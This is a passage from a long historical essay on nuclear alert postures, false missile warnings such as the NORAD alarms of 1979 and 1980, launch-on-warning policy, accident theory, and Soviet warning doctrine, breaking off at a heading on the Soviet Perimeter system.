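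The alarming accident totals for this period cover much more than alert operations. Blair (2014), reviewing a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, cites a document that lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, with 32 serious accidents. Air Force aircraft were involved in 25 accidents in almost the same years, some of them on training or delivery flights. None of the accidents caused a nuclear explosion.

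### The first missile-warning radars

The radar station at Thule began operating on 1 October 1960. It sent its data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado Springs. Four days later, radar echoes from the rising moon set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD.

The official histories of this incident are much calmer than the common story of a very near miss. Ray, in *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an Air Force study of the radar network, records that the system predicted no points of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. The echo also took 20 minutes to climb from the lower radar beam to the upper one, far too slow for a missile. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The computer may well have produced a figure like that, but the people reading it had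 good reasons not to believe it.

More false alarms followed, caused by vehicles driving past the antennas and by the maintenance crews' test equipment. Satellites caused others until engineers installed a filter in July 1961. Fishing trawlers also cut the undersea cables.

A communications failure in late 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, was more worrying. At about 5 a.m. a signal at Strategic Air Command headquarters in Omaha indicated that something had happened to the warning radars. Officers tried to call Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too. A Soviet attack might well have begun by destroying both the radars and Colorado Springs, and duplicate circuits should have made it impossible to lose contact with both by chance. Power ordered the alert bombers to their runways. Contact came back after just over four minutes, and the bombers never took off.

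The duplicate lines turned out to pass through the same point, where the fault occurred. If each of two lines fails on one day in 100 and the failures are unrelated, both are dead on one day in 10,000. But if both also run through a junction that fails on one day in 1,000, they go dead together about 11 times as often, and a third line through the same junction would hardly help.

Fryklund got the story from officials who were eager to show that the safeguards had worked. Their case was reasonable, because the fail-safe procedure would have left at least two hours to check the warning before any bomber went on to its target.

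### What raising the alert level changed

In 1959 the Pentagon set up the defence condition system, or DEFCON, to coordinate increases in the readiness of its forces. The scale runs from 5, for normal peacetime, to 1, for war, though the Strategic Air Command normally stood at 4. *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) traces the system's first use to May 1960. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had walked out of a summit in Paris after his forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the defence secretary ordered a move from 4 to 3 as a precaution.

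In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and American forces around the world went to DEFCON 3. The Strategic Air Command then went to DEFCON 2, the only time it did so in a confrontation with the Soviet Union. Historians usually date the move to DEFCON 2 to 24 October, when the blockade took effect, but the National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* puts it within hours of Kennedy's speech.

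By 24 October the command had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready to strike Soviet targets. It had 65 armed bombers in the air, up from a dozen. It moved many of its medium-range B-47 bombers to other airfields so that the Soviets could not destroy them all at their home bases. *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris, 2012) reports that crews in the Pacific loaded aircraft with nuclear weapons and prepared them to take off immediately. Fighters defending North America also moved to other airfields with their nuclear weapons.

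All of this made the American force harder to destroy, as Wohlstetter would have wanted. It also meant many more people handled live weapons, often at unfamiliar bases and under procedures they had rarely used. The Soviets raised their alert level too, though not as far. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, but the Strategic Air Command stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November.

### Four incidents

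The political scientist Scott Sagan searched military records and interviewed officers for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found accidents and false warnings that had received little attention at the time. Several of them would not have happened, or would have mattered much less, without the alert.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence and took it for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and gave the signal to take off. The pilots there flew fighters armed with nuclear rockets for destroying bombers. They knew there would be no drills during the alert, so they assumed war had started. The base then learned from Duluth that there was no attack, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing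 his headlights to stop them. If the fighters had taken off, they would have been searching for Soviet bombers in skies where American bombers were also flying. The worst likely result was a nuclear explosion over North America, which would have been terrible but would not itself have been an attack on the Soviet Union.

A few hours later, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a long-range Atlas missile across the Pacific. The test had been scheduled before the crisis, and nobody cancelled it. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts from Sagan's book that the missile was ready for its test when the alert began. The Air Force had meanwhile put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads and saw the launch might have thought the war had begun. No safeguard existed to prevent that mistake.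 The danger was probably small, though, because the Soviets had no satellites that could detect a launch and the missile was not heading for their territory.

The incident in Alaska on 27 October was more dangerous. Charles Maultsby, the pilot of a U-2 collecting air samples near the North Pole, got lost when the northern lights hid the stars he was navigating by, and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. American fighters went up to protect him, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. The American pilots had no authority to fire these on their own, but the missiles had no locks, so only the pilots' discipline prevented it. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska, and the two groups of fighters never met. The next day, Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

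On the morning of 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida near Tampa. The station normally tracked satellites, but the Air Force had hurriedly turned it towards Cuba to watch for missiles. A test tape of a simulated attack was running just as a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. The predicted impact time passed within minutes, before anyone had retaliated, and NORAD then checked its network of bomb detectors and found that nothing had exploded. A single reported missile was also a poor reason to start a war, but for those few minutes the warning system gave the country's commanders false information in the middle of a nuclear crisis.

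The best-known near miss of the crisis involved a Soviet submarine, B-59, which the US Navy was trying to force to the surface with depth charges. In the usual account, the officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to approve firing its nuclear torpedo. The danger came from a naval confrontation and a decision aboard the submarine, so the incident is weaker evidence about the danger of keeping bombers and missiles on high alert.

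The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that designers build nuclear weapons systems so that several things have to go wrong before an accidental launch or explosion, and that in most past incidents only one or two did. Many of these incidents were therefore not very dangerous in themselves. But each failure leaves fewer safeguards in place, and in a crisis people are more likely to bypass the remaining ones or misunderstand what they see.

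### Can an organisation be too careful to fail?

Sagan used these records to compare two theories of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Systems are prone to this when they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to step in. A chemical plant is usually both. A university is complex too, but a mistake there rarely spreads within minutes.

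The rival view came from researchers, many of them at Berkeley, who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers. These organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. The researchers attributed this to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, staff trained to make good decisions on the spot, and learning from mistakes. Their explanation became known as high reliability theory.

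Nuclear weapons seemed a hard test for Perrow's theory because the military spent heavily on safety and had strict discipline, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. Sagan thought that if the theory explained near misses even there, it deserved to be taken seriously.

Scott Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained these near-accidents better than high reliability theory did. One reason was that the military had goals besides safety. During the Cuban crisis, crews in Montana worked around a safeguard that normally required two launch control centres to agree, because they were hurrying the first Minuteman missiles into service before the second centre was ready. Another reason was that people who fear blame hide their errors or describe them as successes, which makes it hard for others to learn from those errors.

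Backups could also create new dangers. After the radars at Thule opened, the Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 circling nearby at all hours, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013). If communications failed, the crew could report whether the station had been destroyed. The aircraft that crashed in 1968 was on this duty. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the station, or if one of its bombs had exploded, NORAD would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber meant to check on it. Officers could have taken this for the start of a Soviet attack. The danger was remote, since tests suggested that a bomb in a crash was very unlikely to produce a nuclear explosion.

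In a review of the book quoted by its publisher, Princeton University Press, Perrow wrote that Sagan had brought accident theory "much closer to maturity". Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, objected in 1994 that Sagan had turned their work into a straw man. He said they had described how some organisations manage to be unusually reliable, and had never claimed that good management could make accidents impossible.

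Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who debated Sagan for years about the spread of nuclear weapons, thought that fear of nuclear retaliation makes leaders careful enough to stop an accident from becoming a war. There is some support for this view in the Cuban crisis, when Kennedy and Khrushchev both became more cautious as the danger grew and no false warning led either to order an attack.

Both sides can cite a near miss as support. Sagan takes the bear at Duluth as evidence that an absurd fault can send nuclear-armed fighters towards take-off. An optimist can reply that somebody telephoned, somebody drove onto the runway, and the fighters stayed on the ground. Deciding between them would require knowing how often the last safeguard fails, and nobody can estimate that well from a few decades without a nuclear war. But the incidents refute the stronger belief that careful organisations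 had made such mistakes practically impossible. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan later warned that giving new nuclear states safer weapons could backfire if it encouraged them to think that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert.

### Alert as a signal

The alerts described so far were meant to help vulnerable forces survive, but two alerts after the Cuban missile crisis had a different purpose. In October 1969 Richard Nixon secretly ordered a higher state of readiness, apparently to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to make concessions. He was applying his "madman theory", which held that an opponent will give way to a leader who seems capable of anything. At the end of the alert, less than two years after the crash at Thule, nuclear-armed bombers flew 18-hour missions over northern Alaska.

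The Soviet Union did not help with Vietnam. Burr and Kimball suggest that Soviet leaders may have found the alert pointless or unconvincing, because there was no crisis to explain it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* notes that even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was not briefed on the alert's purpose, and that State Department historians with full access to classified files could not definitively explain it. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judged the operation ineffective and dangerous. They found that commanders resisted some of the president's orders, ignored others and carried out some more vigorously than he had asked, so even a signal he had designed himself could reach the Soviet Union in a form he did not intend.

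The alert of 24 October 1973 was easier to understand. During the Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that Moscow might send troops to Egypt on its own to enforce a ceasefire. Henry Kissinger and other senior officials ordered American forces to DEFCON 3 while Nixon, by Burr and Kimball's account, was too drunk to take part. Burr and Kimball think that Brezhnev was bluffing and that the Americans overreacted. The Soviets were disconcerted but did not respond, and they sent no troops. If Brezhnev was bluffing, however, the fact that no troops went is little evidence that the alert worked.

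These cases look more like chicken than like an assurance game. In 1969 and 1973 the American government raised its alert level, and accepted some extra danger, more in the hope that the other side would back down than out of fear of a first strike. Reassurance about Soviet intentions would not have removed the temptation to take that risk.

### The hotline and the 1971 agreement

The superpowers did cooperate on slow communication, a problem that the Cuban crisis had exposed. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, and near the end Khrushchev broadcast his reply on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline was originally a pair of teleprinter circuits, because written messages are less likely to be mistranslated than a telephone call and give the reader time to think.

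On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a broader agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental and unauthorised launches, and to tell the other immediately about any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. Each also agreed to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk, and to announce planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The duty to report unidentified objects would have applied to something like the false alarm at Thule. The duty to announce launches would probably not have covered the Vandenberg test, because that missile flew southwest across the Pacific.

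Both agreements follow Schelling's advice to make the enemy less likely to panic, and both were easy to accept because neither side lost anything if the other broke its promise. They did not require either government to take weapons off alert or to wait longer before responding to a warning. A message over the hotline could help a president who had an hour to check a suspicious signal, but would be much less useful if a missile was due to land in 10 minutes.

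## 1973 to 1980: launch on warning in US plans and the false alarms at NORAD

In 1962 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, rejected a plan for satellites that would detect Soviet launches, partly because he thought hardened silos had made early warning less important. Only a very close hit could destroy a missile in a silo. By the early 1970s American officials expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough to make such hits, and to carry several warheads each.

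An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each needs at least one missile for every silo he destroys. If each missile carries six warheads that can go to different targets, and he aims two at each silo in case one fails, one missile threatens three silos and 334 missiles threaten a thousand. The Pentagon wanted such warheads for its own force because they could cover more Soviet targets without more missiles.

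The large SS-9 was the Soviet missile that worried Washington most. In 1971 the Defense Department thought it might threaten the Minuteman silos by the middle of the decade, while the intelligence agencies expected the threat later. Paul Nitze, a veteran official on the American arms control delegation, had listed three possible responses in 1970. The United States could build its own first-strike capability, launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. He thought launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but feared that vulnerable silos might force the country into it.

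### From an idea to an option in the war plan

The National Security Archive (2019) has published many of the documents behind this change. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, told Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. McNamara hated the idea, and one witness remembered him telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived.

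The military was keener on launch on warning. In 1968 planners at the Strategic Air Command called it the "best military answer" to one kind of Soviet attack, though they considered it politically unacceptable for the time being. Infrared warning satellites came into service in the early 1970s. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times, so crews were rehearsing it years before it became a formal option.

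Supporters of launch on warning mostly argued that it would deter an attack. Harold Brown, later Carter's defence secretary, wrote in 1970 that the ability to launch on warning would make attacking the silos risky and unattractive, because Soviet planners would have to consider that their warheads might hit empty silos. A 1975 RAND report accepted this argument but advised against announcing the policy. The report did not treat the silo missiles as important enough to justify such a commitment.

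At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Fred Iklé, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called launch on warning "accident prone" and dangerous. Henry Kissinger answered that the command system could prevent any launch without the president's authority. That safeguard would not prevent a launch ordered by a president who believed a false warning. Kissinger and the Pentagon also wanted Moscow to be unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in the United States looking irrational.

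American and Soviet negotiators had discussed launch on warning in 1970, during talks on limiting nuclear weapons. The chief Soviet negotiator said that new warning systems would let governments launch their missiles before an enemy's missiles landed. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, asked whether anyone should launch on signals that might be wrong. General Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, told an American general that as a military man he ought to know the answer. Smith then quoted the US defence secretary, who had said he hoped no American government would ever adopt the strategy. The discussion went little further, and each side had reason to suspect that the other was planning to launch on warning.

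Carter's Pentagon studied the option in 1978 and found that it might help deterrence but was a poor way to protect the missiles. The analysts wrote that a president could decide within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Brown supported the option anyway, as an interim measure until the silo missiles became less vulnerable. It entered the American war plan on 1 October 1979 under the name "launch under attack", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the same way as launch on warning. The option used only Minuteman missiles at first, and planners added bombers and submarines during the 1980s.

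Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted the option cancelled. He argued that the warning system was not good enough to show that American silos were under attack, and that many of the American missiles would fly towards Soviet silos that were already empty. He added that if the president then ordered a larger strike, explosions from the first one could destroy the warheads that followed. The empty silos weaken the case for ever using the option, which could still frighten Soviet planners beforehand but would accomplish much less once their missiles were in the air.

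Odom's memo seems not to have gone beyond Brzezinski. Ronald Reagan later declared in a directive that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but should leave the Soviets very uncertain about what it would do. Launch on warning therefore became part of US plans and training without becoming declared policy.

### Half an hour, minute by minute

The American warning system was designed for a long missile flight and several chances to check the evidence. An attack by Soviet land-based missiles around 1980 would have unfolded roughly as follows.

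| Minutes after Soviet launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' motors, and duty officers compare what they see |
| About 15 | Radars in the far north pick up the missiles |
| About 23 | Last moment for a presidential order, if Minutemen need seven minutes to get clear |
| About 30 | The first warheads reach the silos |

The seven minutes come from the 1975 RAND report. On that estimate, a president willing to act on satellite data alone had up to 18 minutes after the first few minutes of checking. If he waited for the radars, he had eight at most, and officers would need some of that time to interpret the radar data. In its own analysis, the company McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes just to transmit, decode and carry out the order, so the president would have had to decide when the radars first detected an attack. Blair thought those figures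 were out of date and that crews needed three minutes at most.

Missiles from submarines could leave too little time to launch on warning. A 1981 Pentagon study considered a case in which attacks on the command system began three and a half minutes after the first missile left the water. No procedure it examined was fast enough to assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time.

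*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes the series of emergency telephone conferences that officers held while the sensors collected data. The first was a missile display conference, in which duty officers at four command posts compared their screens. If the commander of NORAD thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and they could begin moving aircraft to safety. The last step was a missile attack conference, which included the president. Nobody had called one for a real warning by October 1980.

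However, Carter had practised one in October 1977. The National Security Archive believes he was the first president to take part in such an exercise. More than 20 people were on the line, and David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, remembered Carter asking how he could take advice from people he didn't know. Carter also found the handbook of attack options too complicated and wanted a shorter checklist. His staff learned that the officers who wrote it had been guessing for years what a president would need.

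### Two kinds of sensor

The satellites looked for the infrared light given off by a hot, burning missile motor, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce a similar signal. Radar detects solid objects by bouncing radio waves off them, and it can mistake satellites, debris and, as NORAD learned in 1960, the moon for missiles. Using both makes it much less likely that one natural event will fool the whole system, because radar would find no solid object where the satellites had seen only a reflection, and the satellites would detect no burning motor on a piece of space debris.

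NORAD kept the sensors sensitive and accepted a great many unnecessary alerts. Hart and Goldwater published the official counts.

| Period | Routine missile display conferences | Called to evaluate a possible threat to North America |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

Officers called some routine conferences only because they had moved or adjusted a sensor, so treating these numbers as counts of false alarms, as often happens, makes the system look worse than it was. The 147 possible threats are the more relevant figure, and only four threat assessment conferences took place over the same 18 months. NORAD said that computers and communications equipment also sent false data two or three times a year, but it kept no records of this before June 1980.

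One of the four conferences took place on 3 October 1979, two days after launch under attack entered the war plan. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that he had been woken at 4 a.m. A radar on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. The duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but he hesitated because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted impact time passed. The object was an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Odom wrote that it was chilling to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

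Another conference followed a real launch in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four missiles during a submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected the missiles, and officers had to work out where they were going. Faults in NORAD's computers caused the other two conferences.

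### The test attack of 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The attack was a simulation for testing NORAD's computers that had somehow entered the live warning system.

The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing software when the simulated attack passed into the regular display, and that engineers could not reproduce the failure afterwards. In March 1980, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person or a computer had caused it. His command had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. Many other accounts, including Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* and Wright's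 *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), attribute the false alarm to a technician who loaded the wrong training tape.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Sources disagree about what the nuclear forces did. Wright says missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Forden says the Minuteman control centres received a preliminary warning. But Brown told Carter in a top-secret memo, which Odom (1979) passed on with *NORAD False Alarm*, that no one had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown was writing soon after the event and had little reason to mislead the president about something so easy to check. The missile crews may well have received a warning message without an order to raise their alert level. Wright's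 claim about the bomber crews is harder to reconcile with Brown's memo.

According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight to say confidently that there was no attack. Brown put that at under six minutes. In his account, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed problems within the first minute, because the warning satellites were working normally and showed nothing. The screens also showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them had not.

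Brown thought the episode was reassuring overall because people had corrected a computer mistake. But on 14 November, three days after the story appeared in American newspapers, Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message calling the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger". Brezhnev was particularly worried by reports that senior American leaders had not known about the warning at the time.

In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed Brezhnev's complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp answer. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Moscow had reason to worry. He told the secretary of state that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He called the draft reply "gratuitously snotty". The US government still sent a version of it in December, describing Brezhnev's message as "inaccurate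 and unacceptable", and the Soviets replied that their concern had been natural. If relations had been better, the two sides might have gone on to discuss how each would recognise the other's mistakes.

### The 46-cent chip

Seven months later, NORAD began sending false attack messages without knowing it. To test its communication lines, it continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route, and its staff had no display of the outgoing messages.

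The first sign came on 28 May 1980 and lasted six seconds. Screens at the Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles and those at the alternate command post in Maryland showed 9,000, but nobody moved any forces.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers called NORAD, which had detected nothing. In less than two minutes the command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, reports that the same screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the first false display. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and later it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

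By then everyone involved was convinced that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the displays at the command posts showed different numbers that followed no sensible pattern. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was coming. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground. The bomber alert ended after 33 minutes.

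NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false alarm recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. A software change made after the first alarm should have caught the bad message but did not. Bomber crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. The president's aircraft did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

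Brzezinski's telephone call probably took place in June 1980. According to Robert Gates, a former member of his staff, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom reported that other warning systems showed nothing. He had let his wife sleep, thinking everyone would be dead in half an hour. Gates's account mentions exercise tapes, which fit the alarm of 9 November 1979, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account gives that date for the call. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. That date better fits the hour of the call and the large, round missile count, since the November alarm came later in the morning. Gates may have merged the two incidents.

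After the false alarms, NORAD changed its routine message so that it no longer resembled an attack, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. Duty officers at the Strategic Air Command had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, they had to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors first.

### How much danger there was

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war in June. Officers had treated the data sceptically, and starting a bomber's engines is a long way from sending it to attack. The GAO, the auditing office of Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgments are compatible if the auditors meant steps far short of war, such as getting bombers ready. The evidence favours the senators on whether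 anyone nearly launched missiles.

Even so, the confusion that followed worried the senators, who asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* blamed poor management and inadequate computers as well as the chip. The Air Force had begun the upgrade in 1968, and federal rules had it buy warning computers much as other offices bought payroll computers.

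In a memo published by the National Security Archive, Brown also told Carter that bombers on ground alert had to react to any missile warning, however unlikely. A false alarm could therefore set off activity that Soviet intelligence might notice. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction, which is the feedback in Schelling's model of warning systems. An unnamed official could not rule it out and said only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

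### How much an alarm should be believed

The probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship, but it is easier to follow by counting days. As an invented example, suppose a sensor catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

If the chance of an attack on any day in a calm period is 1 in 100,000, a million such days would include about 10 attacks. The sensor would detect about 9.9 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of alarms would be real.

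Now suppose a crisis has raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100. A million days like this would include 10,000 attacks. The same sensor would catch 9,900 of them and give 990 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms would be real. Officers who are right to ignore an alarm in a quiet year might therefore be right to take the same alarm very seriously in a crisis.

If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first, makes errors independently of it, and detects nothing, the probability that a warning during a crisis is real falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent. The second sensor would miss only 99 of the 9,900 real attacks but would detect nothing in 989 of the 990 false alarms. Officers did something close to this in 1979 and 1980 when they checked the satellites and radars.

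Shared faults can remove most of this protection. In the calm period, if both sensors report an attack and their errors are independent, the attack is 91 percent likely to be real, because a false alarm on both is so rare. But if one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that also triggers the second, the figure is only about 9 percent, because the second report may come from the same fault as the first.

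The lack of a warning from the second sensor can also mislead. If an enemy could cut that sensor's communications in half of all real attacks, receiving no warning from it would lower the probability of an attack only from 91 percent to 83 percent. The Joint Chiefs took this possibility seriously enough to write an exercise in which saboteurs disabled the satellites' ground links.

The McDonnell Douglas analysts had called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". They may have been right about the sensors, but the false attacks of 1979 and 1980 entered through the computers that combined or relayed sensor data. Officers could bypass those computers because satellites and some radars had direct links to each command post. The random numbers in June 1980 also helped, since a fault that sent every command post the same plausible attack would have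 been much harder to dismiss.

### Attempts to estimate the risk

Since no false alarm has led to a nuclear war, researchers have to estimate the probability of each step from alarm to war and multiply these probabilities. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used American false-alarm data to study the danger that, during a crisis, officers would not resolve an alarm before the time for a decision ran out.

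A hypothetical calculation shows how much the available time matters in such a model. The rate for early 1980 gives about 11 possible threats in a 30-day crisis. Suppose officers take one minute on average to explain each, and the chance of a longer delay falls exponentially. The chance that at least one alarm is still unexplained after 10 minutes is about 0.05 percent. After only five minutes, it is about 7 percent. Missiles close to the coast could therefore increase the danger far out of proportion to the minutes lost. The weakest assumption in this approach is how a president would respond to an unexplained alarm. He might launch or wait, and the records of alarms cannot show how often he would do either.

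Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, covered errors by both countries. They used fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of events that could lead to a launch, and treated false alarms as random events with an average rate. Depending on the assumptions, their estimates of the chance of inadvertent war run from roughly 1 in 100,000 a year to about 7 percent a year, which would make a war more likely than not within ten years. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about whether leaders would launch on an alarm that had passed every earlier check, since there is no record from which to estimate that chance.

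*A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) widened the question to 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, including deliberate attacks and escalation from a conventional war. It collected 60 historical incidents to help estimate the probabilities but did not calculate a total probability. Using the incidents for such estimates still requires judging how many of them could have ended in war.

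## 1980 to 1991: Soviet warning, Petrov and Able Archer

Historians know much less about Soviet false alarms than about American ones. Almost no Soviet documents on them are public, so researchers depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) draws on this evidence and concludes that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, did not plan to launch on warning.

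### Waiting for the first explosion

In the second half of the 1960s, Soviet missile designers quarrelled over strategy so fiercely that people called the dispute the "small civil war". The government appointed a commission, which recommended riding out an attack and retaliating afterwards rather than launching on warning.

This was partly because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. The other reason was that the Soviet Union had no radars as far forward as the American ones in Greenland, so its own would detect an attack late. It began developing warning satellites in the early 1970s, but Podvig thinks they added little time for a decision, presumably because a careful commander would still have waited for radar to confirm a satellite warning.

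The launch procedure reflected this. In peacetime the Soviet command system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system raised an alarm, the General Staff, the military's top command, would check it and set up a conference call, almost certainly with the country's leader and the defence minister. They could then send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would wait for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then the leaders could choose not to retaliate, for example if a single explosion looked like an accident.

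In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate sooner. An attacker's warheads cannot all land at once, so missiles that survived the first explosions might be launched before the rest arrived. Engineers strengthened the silos so that a missile could be launched even after a warhead had hit a neighboring silo. The Soviet term for this is usually translated as "launch under attack", which is confusing because the American option of that name meant launching before any warheads landed.

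Soviet planners could wait because they thought a small surviving force would be enough. One document suggests that they expected about 15 percent of their mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. They also kept no bombers on alert. Soviet silo missiles were on high alert in that they were armed and could launch quickly once ordered, but nobody planned to launch them in response to a satellite report.

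A study by the CIA's Soviet analysts, published by the National Security Archive in 2025, seems to contradict this. The Archive says it shows that the Soviet Union did have a doctrine of launch on warning. But the passages the Archive quotes describe a "strong bias for preemption", meaning a plan to strike first if NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons. A government could plan to do that during a European war and still refuse to fire at the United States in response to a satellite alarm in peacetime. Podvig's evidence on the command procedure is more direct, since it comes from people who worked on Soviet nuclear forces, whereas the CIA analysts relied on Warsaw Pact military writings. Preemption is harder to rule out. Podvig says the Soviet Union could not disarm the United States and had no plan to, but that would not exclude a first strike in Europe.

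The Soviet Union never tried to explain its launch procedure to the United States. American officials saw the new Soviet missiles of the 1970s as preparations for a first strike, and they doubted the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union had adopted a fairly patient posture but got almost none of the benefit that Schelling expected from visible restraint.

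### Perimeter

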